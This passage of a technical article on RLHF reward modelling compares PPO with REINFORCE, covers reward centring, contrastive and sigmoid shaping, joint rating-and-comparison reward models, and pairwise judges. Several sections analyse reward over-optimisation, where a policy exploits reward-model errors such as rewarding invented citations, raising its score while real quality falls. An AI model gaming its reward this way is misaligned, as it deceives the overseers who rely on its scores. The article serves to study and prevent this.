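| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

The REINFORCE policy writes longer answers, which the GPT-4 judge may favour, but length can't explain the whole difference because the policy also leads by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. REINFORCE also raised the reward model's score much more than PPO did. Whatever its faults, the reward model could train a much stronger policy than PPO's results suggested.

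Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from the baselines. PPO's value model can be biased or unstable, while the leave-one-out baseline is an unbiased average of actual scores. Prompt offsets may also contribute. If the usual score is −14.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the value model has to learn both levels, and a 2-point error in its estimate is twice the size of a 1-point gap between responses. Starting the value model from the reward model, as they did, should make these levels easier to learn. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the two algorithms used different learning rates and PPO used a smaller KL coefficient for part of its training.

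Lin and colleagues also had trouble with PPO's value model in 2023, when they trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. In failed runs, the policy suddenly began refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences, and its reward dropped. The value model's loss rose sharply just before the collapse or at the same time. Lowering the KL coefficient as far as 0.05 raised the final reward. Below that, the policy collapsed before it reached its best reward, a pattern they saw across more than 20 runs.

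Batches of 128 and 2,048 responses were both unstable, so they settled on 512. Changing the value model's learning rate didn't help. When the policy collapsed, it helped to go back to the version from three iterations earlier, restart the value model, and train it alone for one iteration before resuming policy updates. The policy usually collapsed again after another 10 to 20 iterations, but by then its reward was much higher.

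The lower limit of 0.05 doesn't apply to every reward model. Wang and colleagues ran PPO with coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01 and still improved the policy. Differences in reward scale and the much larger policy may explain part of this. Lin and colleagues describe fitting a Bradley-Terry model as the typical first step of RLHF, so they probably used one as their reward model. But we can't tell whether the loss caused the collapses without runs that use a regression reward model in the same setup.

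PPO can also diverge when the reward doesn't come from preference training. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained small language models to answer medical exam questions, using a reward that included scores from an unmodified language model acting as a judge. Every part of the reward lies between 0 and 1, so it has neither the large offsets nor the growing gaps of a Bradley-Terry model. PPO's loss still passed 28.9 by step 31 in all four configurations. They attribute the divergence to the value model, which had to divide one score per response among the tokens, and they limit this conclusion to their setup of a single GPU and a batch size of 1.

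GRPO, which has no value model, did better with Tanna and Jindal's reward. It improved models with 3 billion and 3.8 billion parameters over supervised fine-tuning. On a 7-billion-parameter model, however, training collapsed between steps 250 and 500 in every configuration. Tanna and Jindal attribute this to the way their implementation added the KL penalty to the loss, though the smaller models trained with the same formula without collapsing. Removing the value model therefore removes only one source of instability.

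### Fixing the offset in the reward model

A developer can also correct the scores. One way is to centre them while training the reward model, by adding a penalty on the sum of the two scores:

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\lambda\,(r_w+r_l)^2$$

The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum. If each response's score can be set independently, the penalty moves the midpoint of each pair to zero without changing the difference. In the earlier example, the scores of −15 and −14 become −0.5 and 0.5, and so do the scores of 0 and 1. Normalising over the batch then gives +1 for both better responses and −1 for both worse ones.

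In a real network, prompts share parameters, so the centring only partly carries over to new prompts. Centring also doesn't limit the reward scale, since scores of −100 and 100 sum to zero. It makes scores less useful for comparing answers across prompts, because a pair of excellent answers has the same midpoint as a pair of poor ones.

### Using differences between responses

Another remedy leaves the reward model alone and uses only differences between scores. For two responses to the same prompt, the policy update is

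$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\tfrac12\,(r_1-r_2)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

The offset cancels in the first bracket. If response 1 scores higher, the update makes it more likely and response 2 less likely, in proportion to the gap between their scores. Without clipping, this is the same update as REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and two samples. Wu and colleagues built pairwise PPO on this idea in 2023, and Shen and colleagues credit it with making training more stable and efficient. The reward model still scores each response separately, so the method doesn't need a model that compares responses directly. The method keeps the reward scale, so β still has to suit the reward model.

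Shen and colleagues compare each response with older ones instead. Before reinforcement learning, they sample k responses to every training prompt from the fine-tuned starting model, and score them. During PPO, the reward is the new response's score minus the average of those k scores:

$$r_{\text{contrast}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r(x,y_j^{\text{base}})$$

A contrastive reward is a response's score minus the starting model's average score on the same prompt. A score of −14 on a prompt where the starting model averages −14.5 becomes 0.5. If the policy improves, its average reward rises above zero. The value model still has to learn that rise, but it no longer has to learn a different starting level for every prompt.

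Shen and colleagues also argue that contrastive rewards give less weight to prompts on which the reward model is uncertain. They prove that the average contrastive reward is smaller on such prompts, but that average doesn't determine the exact policy gradient. Subtracting the same number from every score on a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so any benefit must come from less noisy updates, a more accurate value model or a change of scale.

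Tests of the method used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. GPT-4 judged the answers, and three people settled the cases where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent. With five baseline responses per prompt, the new policy beat ordinary PPO on 32.4% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 14.7%, a lead of 17.7 points. The lead was 15.7 points with one baseline response and 11.7 with three. On helpfulness prompts, the leads with one, three and five baseline responses were 2.9, 14.7 and 18.5 points.

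Each comparison used about 100 prompts, which gives these leads a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points, so the best number of baseline responses is unclear. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. One gives a lead of 23.0 points for helpfulness instead of 18.5, and the percentages for one summary comparison add up to 103.

Other measures show smaller gains. Scored by UltraRM, a separate reward model, the new policy won 54.4% of comparisons with PPO on the helpful and harmless data and 51.8% on a safety dataset. With a Mistral model, it scored 6.90 on MT Bench and PPO scored 6.88. The clearest gain in that experiment was resistance to prompts designed to get around safety training, which succeeded 4.3% of the time instead of 11.6%.

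The comparison with PPO also mixes two changes. Subtracting the baseline makes the average reward much smaller, so Shen and colleagues multiply the contrastive reward by a factor that restores the original average. If the raw scores average 6 and the contrastive ones 0.5, that factor is 12. Multiplying by 12 makes every gap between rewards 12 times larger, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 12. Some of the gain could therefore come from a weaker KL penalty. The factor is also unstable early in training, when the policy is close to the starting model and the average contrastive reward is near zero.

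### Limiting extreme scores with a sigmoid

Subtracting a baseline does nothing about very large gaps. Sigmoid shaping, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits them by passing the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score through the sigmoid function:

$$r_{\text{shaped}}(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

For a Bradley-Terry model, this is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the new response to the reference. It lies between 0 and 1, and any offset that the prompt adds to both rewards cancels inside the brackets.

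| Lead over the reference | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.9997 |

Raising the lead from 0 to 4 adds 0.48 to the shaped reward, but raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. The policy therefore gets little extra reward for extreme scores, which are also the most likely to be wrong on unfamiliar responses. Shaping also limits how strongly near-certain preferences affect the optimal policy. With β = 0.1, a lead of 4 multiplies a response's odds relative to the reference by about 2 × 10¹⁷ under the raw score and by 124 under the shaped one. The shaped reward can't multiply the odds by more than $e^{10}$, however large the raw gap.

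The sigmoid leaves little variance in the reward once the policy has improved. If all the policy's responses score 4 to 5 points above the reference, the sigmoid shrinks a gap of 1 point between two responses to about 0.011, and the gradient shrinks by a factor of nearly 90. Choosing new reference responses from the improved policy would bring these margins back towards zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. GRPO would also restore the size of the updates, because it divides by the spread within each group, but this can undo the sigmoid's limit on extreme scores. In a group of two, for example, the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the sigmoid.

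## When the reward model misjudges responses unlike its training data

A reward model can rank almost every pair of responses correctly and still push a policy toward bad responses. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores every response exactly right except for the one in 1,000 that uses a trick, such as a list of impressive invented citations. The reward model gives these responses a score of 10, though their real quality is −2. It still ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The table shows what happens if we sample n responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

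| n | Chosen responses that use the trick | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.90 | 1.71 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.82 | 2.07 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 4.45 | 1.74 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 7.58 | −0.12 |

The score keeps rising, but the quality peaks and then falls below where it started. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, because each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether or not their scores are accurate. As the policy uses the trick more often, it writes more responses of a kind that annotators rarely or never judged. The reward model stays fixed, so nothing corrects its mistake.

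With either a Bradley-Terry or a regression loss, a reward model can overrate the trick in this example if its training data contain no labels that count against it.

### The curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which served as the true reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

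$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. Both values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, and returns to zero when the divergence reaches 25. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

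The true reward peaked higher with larger reward models. A KL penalty didn't raise the true reward at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. The constants come from 2022 models and a simulated judge, so a developer today can't use them to decide when to stop.

### A reward model that predicted measurements

If over-optimisation came from the Bradley-Terry loss or from vague human preferences, it should disappear when a reward model learns to predict something measurable. Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a test from engineering in *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*. Their policy takes a two-dimensional sketch of lines, arcs and points, and adds rules such as "these lines are parallel". A sketch is fully constrained when the rules leave no part of it free to move. A program called a constraint solver can check this, usually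 in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

Casey and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict the solver's results, including the percentage of fully constrained curves and whether the sketch would keep its shape. PPO steadily raised the predicted score, while the real percentage of fully constrained curves fell. They attribute this to the training data having too few sketches with conflicting or redundant rules. When the policy tried new combinations of rules, the fixed reward model's errors grew. The model had this weakness whether they trained it on one result per sketch or on feedback for each rule.

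So over-optimisation doesn't require human preferences. The study is less useful for comparing losses because it doesn't specify the reward model's loss or give numbers for the failed run. Percentages and yes-or-no results suggest regression and classification losses, but that is a guess.

PPO also failed when the solver itself supplied the reward. Training collapsed because most sketches earned low or neutral rewards and very few earned high ones. This doesn't explain the failure of the first run, in which PPO did raise the score it was given.

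Other algorithms did well with the solver's reward. RLOO fully constrained 93.1% of sketches and GRPO 91.6%, compared with 34.2% after supervised fine-tuning. Exact feedback removes prediction errors, but the developer still has to decide what to reward. ReMax, another policy-gradient method, fully constrained 79.8% of sketches, but the share that kept their shape fell from 92.5% to 75.8%, even though the reward penalized distortion.

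### Training one network on comparisons and ratings

One possible remedy is to give the reward model more information about why a response is good. The joint model that Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026 does this with the Bradley-Terry and regression outputs described earlier. With f(x, y) as the features that the outputs share, its loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(w_S^{\top}[f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)]\big)+\big\|W_M^{\top}f(x',y')-s\big\|^2$$

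where s is the list of ratings for response y′ to prompt x′. Unlike training first on ratings and then on comparisons, this updates the network on both kinds of label at once. After training, the developer can use the Bradley-Terry output alone, the average of the attribute outputs, or a mix of the two.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can't easily trick such a model, because a response has to do well on several attributes at once. Their first theorem says that for some constants c and ε, every response satisfies

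$$r_{\text{attributes}}(x,y)\ \ge\ c\,r_{\text{BT}}(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

The left side is the average attribute score. Both scores are weighted sums of the same features, so the attribute score equals c times the Bradley-Terry score plus a remainder, and ε limits the size of the remainder. The constant c is positive if ratings tend to rise in the direction that separates preferred responses from rejected ones.

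This guarantee is weak. If c is 0.3 and ε is 3, a Bradley-Terry score of 8 guarantees only that the attribute score is at least −0.6. Both scores are the model's own predictions, so a response that gets too high a score from one output can also get too high a score from the others. The proof treats the features as fixed, so it applies equally to attribute outputs that a developer adds to a finished Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't explain why training the attribute and Bradley-Terry outputs together should help.

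A lemma then connects the two losses. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so an error in the reward gap changes the predicted preference by at most a quarter as much. From this, they bound the average error in the preference probability by

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. The bound needs the errors on the two responses not to offset each other in opposite directions. If one score is 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low, the probability can be wrong by 0.245, but the formula allows only 0.177. The connection also runs only one way, since prompt offsets can leave the squared error large when the Bradley-Terry loss is low.

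The paper's second theorem shows that joint training gives both outputs a lower error than training either alone, because each kind of label adds information about the shared parameters. The theorem assumes that one setting of the parameters fits both kinds of label and that there is plenty of data. It gives no guarantee for responses unlike the training data.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

The experiments support joint training better than the theorems do. For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 Skywork comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, then trained policies on 20,000 examples from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback served as the true reward. The policy and the smaller reward models started from Gemma 2B. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, which left the policy free to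 exploit the reward models' errors.

The alternatives compared with the joint model included ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, and GRM, a Bradley-Terry model that also keeps training on text generation. GRM raised the true reward during PPO, but with best-of-n sampling the true reward fell as n grew. With ODIN, the true reward rose slightly under best-of-n sampling and declined under PPO. With the joint model, the true reward rose steadily in both tests and ended highest. The joint model's Bradley-Terry output did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute outputs.

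The size of the reward model also mattered. Neither the ordinary Bradley-Terry model nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation on the unfamiliar prompts when built from Mistral 7B, though the joint model still did better.

They also measured accuracy on two sets of comparisons outside the training data. These models were trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons, and the joint model also on HelpSteer2.

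| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | MT-Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| With margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| With label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Three models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Joint training | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

Joint training improved on the ordinary model by 9.8 points on HHH-Alignment but only 2.2 on MT-Bench, where it tied with GRM and came slightly behind the three combined models. With 40,000 comparisons, it gained 7.1 points on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. The gain on familiar data was about 4 points with both training set sizes, so joint training seems to make the reward model better in general, with an extra benefit on some unfamiliar data.

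The joint model's Bradley-Terry output also trained a better policy than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model did, as judged by GPT-4o on 500 Unified-Feedback prompts. GPT-4o preferred the first policy's answer 75.7% of the time and the second's 23.8% of the time. Both reward models had learned from 40,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons, so this result doesn't test unfamiliar prompts.

The researchers scored responses from the ordinary model's policy on the five HelpSteer2 attributes to see what that model was rewarding. Complexity and verbosity had risen, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence had fallen. The scores came from the joint model, so they aren't independent evidence, but they are consistent with the drop in true reward.

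### Extra labels or a joint loss

The joint model is trained on ratings that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model doesn't use, so its advantage could come from these extra labels alone. Two of the experiments help to test whether it does.

In the main test, the researchers kept only the HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so the ratings added no new text. They also trained a Bradley-Terry model and a regression model separately and combined their scores. This pair avoided the declines seen with GRM and ODIN, which suggests that the ratings help. But under best-of-n sampling, the pair did worse than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model alone because the regression model was weak. The joint model, trained on the same kinds of labels, did better than the pair, so sharing a network also helped.

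In the second experiment, which tested the regression side, the researchers turned HelpSteer2's ratings into comparisons and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both. The average of the attribute outputs scored 56.8 on RewardBench, compared with 51.3 for regression alone. The same procedure on UltraFeedback raised the score from 50.0 to 56.3. Because the comparisons added no information to the ratings, these gains must come from the training method.

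However, both starting points are close to guessing. In experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, regression models of 3 to 6 billion parameters averaged 77.6 after training on HelpSteer2. The Bradley-Terry loss may therefore have made up for poor regression training, and it might improve a well-trained model much less. The paper's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model beats a 70-billion-parameter one is based on a 0.2-point difference, 89.0 against 88.8, and the larger model is the older regression model from the PPO comparison described earlier. Later regression models of that size scored 92.4 and 93.0.

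Neither experiment shows how much of the protection against over-optimisation comes from the ratings and how much from the squared-error loss. A developer could test this by turning the ratings into comparisons, one set per attribute, and training every output with the Bradley-Terry loss. If that worked as well, the protection would come from the ratings rather than the squared-error loss. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run, or a PPO run with the regression model alone.

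### Contrastive losses on the features

Another line of work adds contrastive training. *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds a contrastive loss that acts on the network's features and doesn't need preference labels. This loss is different from the Bradley-Terry loss, which is sometimes also called contrastive because it compares two scores.

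In the simplest version, called SimCSE, the network reads each response twice. Dropout, which switches off a random 5% of the values inside the network, makes the two feature vectors slightly different. For response i, call them $h_i$ and $h_i'$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_i,h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h_i,h_j')/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers every response in the batch and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Training pulls the two vectors for one response together and pushes vectors for different responses apart. Suppose τ is 0.05, a response's two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and the only other response in the batch has a cosine of 0.8 with it. The loss is then 0.127. If the second cosine falls to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.0003.

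The Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to score the better response higher, so it separates features along one direction, the one that determines the score. The contrastive loss separates any two different responses, even if they are equally good. It depends only on the angles between vectors, so lengthening them doesn't reduce it, whereas widening a correct reward gap always reduces the Bradley-Terry loss. Chen and colleagues add the two losses, hoping that richer features will stop the reward model from relying on a few easy cues.

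They tested four versions on Llama 2 7B. Two use SimCSE and two use SwAV, which sorts responses into clusters and predicts the cluster of one copy of a response from the other copy. For each method, one version works on single responses and the other on the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses.

| Reward model | Helpful and harmless (familiar) | Summaries (familiar) | WebGPT (unfamiliar) | Stanford SHP (unfamiliar) |
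|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry only | 73.69 | 73.22 | 60.21 | 52.05 |
| With SwAV | 74.09 | 73.75 | 62.77 | 53.11 |
| With SwAV on differences | 73.59 | 73.13 | 62.10 | 53.51 |
| With SimCSE | 74.58 | 73.48 | 60.35 | 53.69 |
| With SimCSE on differences | 73.77 | 73.40 | 62.10 | 54.34 |

The gains are small but mostly larger on unfamiliar data, as expected if the method works. Accuracy on Stanford SHP remains close to chance. The contrastive loss may not explain all of the improvement. The contrastive models were trained with batches of 16 and the ordinary model with batches of 32, so the contrastive models were updated twice as many times on the same data. Their training also applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the dropout copies, which could reduce overfitting even without a contrastive term.

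The policies trained with these reward models did somewhat better. The SimCSE policy beat ordinary PPO on 66 of 100 harmlessness prompts and lost on 7, but on helpfulness prompts it won only 35 and lost 21. The SwAV policy tied with ordinary PPO on 86 of the harmlessness prompts. On Arena-Hard, all four contrastive policies scored 54 to 57 against a baseline of 50, and their answers were 7 to 17% longer.

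Chen and colleagues also report steadier rewards during PPO, even without a KL penalty. This is weak evidence against over-optimisation, since a policy can smoothly increase its score from a faulty reward model. Their win rates are more informative because they don't depend on the reward model's score.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same method and the same harmlessness results. The two teams overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues didn't include the method in their later comparison.

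### Better labels and a changing policy

*Secrets of RLHF* also has evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss can work well with cleaner data. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and averaged the models' reward gaps for each pair. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the response that the annotator had rejected scored higher on average. On the 500 validation pairs where the models disagreed most strongly with the annotators, GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the original labels.

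They then reversed the labels on the most doubtful 10% of pairs and trained a new reward model, still with the Bradley-Terry loss. PPO without a KL penalty became steadier, and divergence rose gradually instead of jumping suddenly as it had before. The resulting policy beat the ordinary one on 66% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 10%, about the same as with SimCSE. Some of the trouble in the original run therefore came from the labels. However, the method relies on the ten models making different mistakes, and models trained on the same data often make the same ones.

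Cleaning the labels on old responses doesn't provide labels for new ones. Wang and colleagues found that as PPO changed the policy, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. Their remedy, MetaRM, uses new responses without human labels. At each step, it temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread out the scores of the policy's current responses. It then computes the update that would help the adjusted model fit the original comparisons, and applies that update to the model as it was before the adjustment. The reward model therefore learns more from the comparisons that also help it tell the new responses apart.

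They report that policies kept improving for three to four rounds of this. But the spreading step doesn't use any information about which new response is better, so it can also widen a gap that points the wrong way. In the example at the start of this section, the reward model already separates responses that use the trick from ordinary ones by a wide margin. Only a judgement of a response that uses the trick would show that the margin has the wrong sign.

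## Models that compare two responses directly

Suppose two solutions to a math problem are identical except that one drops a minus sign in the last line. A reward model that scores each solution separately has to score them differently because of a single character. A direct comparison model reads both together, so it can find the line where they differ and judge that line.

The model can be a language model acting as a judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a prompt and two responses, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring each response from 0 to 10. Other judges end by naming the better response.

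A comparison model can also be a small network that outputs a probability. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, built one to improve a model that generates driving videos. It compares two images of the same car. A frozen image network turns them into lists of features $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a smaller network h reads both lists, in both orders:

$$s_{12}=h(z_1,z_2),\qquad s_{21}=h(z_2,z_1),\qquad P(1\text{ beats }2)=\sigma\Big(\frac{s_{12}-s_{21}}{2}\Big)$$

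If $s_{12}$ is 1.2 and $s_{21}$ is −0.4, the first image wins with probability 0.69. Swapping the images gives 0.31, and the two probabilities always sum to 1.

If h were a single linear layer, with weights a on the first list and b on the second, the expression inside the sigmoid would be

$$\tfrac12(a-b)^{\top}z_1-\tfrac12(a-b)^{\top}z_2$$

This is the difference between two separate scores, so the model is a Bradley-Terry reward model. The comparison model can do more only because h has several layers, which let the importance of a feature in one image depend on the other image.

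### Turning choices into rewards

One way to get a reward for each response is to sample a group of N responses, compare every pair and use each response's win rate:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[P(i\text{ beats }j)>\tau\big]$$

With τ = 0.5, every win counts, however narrow. In the driving study, Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 and set τ to 0.85, so a close comparison counts as a win for neither side.

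If four responses have a clear order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the best response is much better than the others or only slightly better. Win rates remove prompt offsets and avoid the tiny reward gaps that can slow training. But without a high threshold, an uncertain comparison counts as much as a confident one.

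Win rates within a group also can't show progress, because without ties they always average one half, however good the responses become. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared videos from the current policy with videos from the original model every five steps. The score started at 0.5 and rose steadily, but it came from the same comparison model that supplied the rewards, so it couldn't reveal over-optimisation.

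Aggarwal and colleagues instead averaged each response's scores over all its comparisons, which keeps some information about the size of the differences. They also tried a method that needs fewer comparisons: it picks one response at random as a pivot and compares each of the others with it. If the judge only picks the better response in each pair, this method only sorts the other responses into better and worse than the pivot. In a group of eight with a clear order, the pivot is the best or the worst a quarter of the time, and the other seven then all get the same reward.

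The number of judgements grows at very different rates.

| Method | Judgements for n responses | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | n | 8 | 16 |
| Pivot, one order | n − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Pivot, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 30 |
| All pairs, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 | 240 |
| All triples, one order | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 56 | 560 |

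Each comparison also involves reading two responses, so judging all pairs in a group of eight in both orders means reading 112 responses instead of 8. Aggarwal and colleagues used 32 prompts with eight responses each in a training step, which requires 256 single scores or 1,792 comparisons, each with written reasoning. The driving model needs much less computation because it can compute each image's features once and then run only the small network h on each pair.

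### When the order changes the answer

Language models often change their choice when the same two responses appear in the opposite order. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang et al., 2026) tested this by having three models that can read images choose the better of two edited images, once in each order.

| Model | Average accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Accuracy when the choices agree |
|---|---|---|---|
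| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 55.9% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 45.3% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 74.6% | 71% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a model that changes its choice when the order is swapped is right once and wrong once. When they chose the same response in both orders, the 8-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models were equally accurate, but the smaller model did so on fewer pairs. Choosing at random would give the same response in both orders half the time. Qwen3.5-9B did so slightly less often, which suggests a preference for one position.

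The usual remedy is to judge the pair in both orders and average the log-odds. Suppose the difference in quality adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the better response, and position adds 1 when that response comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. The judge then picks the better response with log-odds of 1.4 (80%) in the first case and −0.6 (35%) in the second. The average is 0.4, so the effect of position cancels. The formula in the driving study does the same thing.

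The remedy recovers less if the judge outputs only a choice. In this example, the judge would usually pick whichever response came first, so its two choices would produce a tie. A tie is better than rewarding the wrong response, but the policy still learns nothing from the pair. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a quarter of all pairs would end in a tie.

### Preference cycles and a moving target

Judging each pair in both orders doesn't prevent preference cycles, which no single score can represent. A judge might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, whichever response comes first. If a group contains one response of each kind, all three have a win rate of one half, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the responses are instead compared with a single pivot, the ranking depends on which response is the pivot. With A as the pivot, C ranks above B, but with B as the pivot, A ranks first and C last.

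A cycle can also stop the policy from settling. Suppose the policy writes A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%, and a tie between identical responses counts as half a win for each. Against a random response from the policy, A then wins 70% of the time, B 50% and C 30%, so training makes A more common. Once A makes up 60% of responses and the other two 20% each, C has the highest win rate, at 70%, and A's has fallen to 50%. The rewards changed only because the policy did, so training can keep moving the policy round the cycle.

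A reward model that gives each response a fixed score can't cause this problem, and a KL penalty works against it.

### Single scores, pairs and triples with the same judge

Aggarwal and colleagues tested how much the judging format matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and used an untrained copy of the same model as the judge. The judge scored responses one at a time, each paired with a pivot response, in all possible pairs, or in all possible groups of three. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policies' answers with reference answers.

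| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard 2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Single scores | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with a pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All triples | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

All pairs did best on AlpacaEval and creative writing, and triples did best on the hard prompts. The clearest difference is on the hard prompts, where all pairs led single scores by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points for each. On creative writing, the margins of error for all pairs and single scores overlap.

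The gain could come from averaging more scores as well as from comparing responses. In a group of eight, judging all pairs in both orders gives each response 14 scores, while single scoring gives it one. The pivot method gives most responses only two, and its results were close to those of single scoring. A fairer test would score each response 14 times on its own and average the results, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't report one. The benchmarks' possible bias towards comparisons, mentioned earlier, may also have contributed to the gain.

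Even so, the small judge did well against much larger Bradley-Terry reward models. When it compared all pairs, it trained a better policy on all three measures than Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model whose policy scored 43.0, 6.0 and 8.4. Athene-RM, which also has 8 billion parameters, did better on creative writing, at 15.8, but worse on the other two measures.

For mathematics, the researchers used only judges that read one response at a time. An answer is either right or wrong, so a judge doesn't need a second one. The policy's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems started at 35.2%. It reached 36.1% with the best of three ordinary reward models, 38.8% with an untrained copy of the policy as the judge, and 41.9% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter judge.

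Training that larger judge on the policy's own responses raised the result to 43.4%. Another model labeled 16 solutions per problem, sampled from the policy, as correct or incorrect, and reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for matching those labels. When the training solutions came from a different model, the policy reached only 40.4% or 41.1%, lower than with the untrained judge. Reward models therefore still have difficulty with unfamiliar responses even when they write out their reasoning.

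### A closer match in driving scenes

In the driving study, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same pairs of car images, with the same frozen image network. The model that compared two images directly picked the better one in 95% of test pairs, and the model that scored each image separately did so in 91%.

These pairs have no human labels. The video generator draws cars less well when it has fewer rough guide images to work from, so the researchers generated each scene with a guide for every frame, every second frame and every fourth frame, and treated the car with more guides as the better one. They also distorted the images so that the models couldn't rely on sharpness alone. The test shows which model better recognised this kind of damage, which may differ from what people would notice.

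The single-score model was also handicapped because its scores could lie only between 0 and 1. The largest possible reward gap was therefore 1, and the highest probability it could give to any preference was 73%. It could still rank every pair correctly, but the Bradley-Terry loss kept pushing the scores of even easy pairs towards the ends of that range. A model without this limit might have come closer to 95%.

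Zhang and colleagues then trained a video policy with each model on five unusual scenarios, such as a car rolling over. The paper's pictures show better shapes and textures with comparison rewards, but it doesn't report scores or human ratings for the two policies. The reward calculation also differed, because the policy trained with comparisons received win rates and the other received raw scores. Converting the single scores into win rates could have separated the effect of the reward model from that of the calculation.

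Seeing both responses doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, models that wrote out a comparison were less accurate than models that scored responses separately.

### Learning to give single scores from pairs

Bai and colleagues trained their image generators with single scores because judges that compared two images were inconsistent and needed too much computation. Some of their runs used groups of 24 images, where comparing every pair in both orders would take 552 comparisons per prompt. They used preference pairs only to train the judge that gave the scores.

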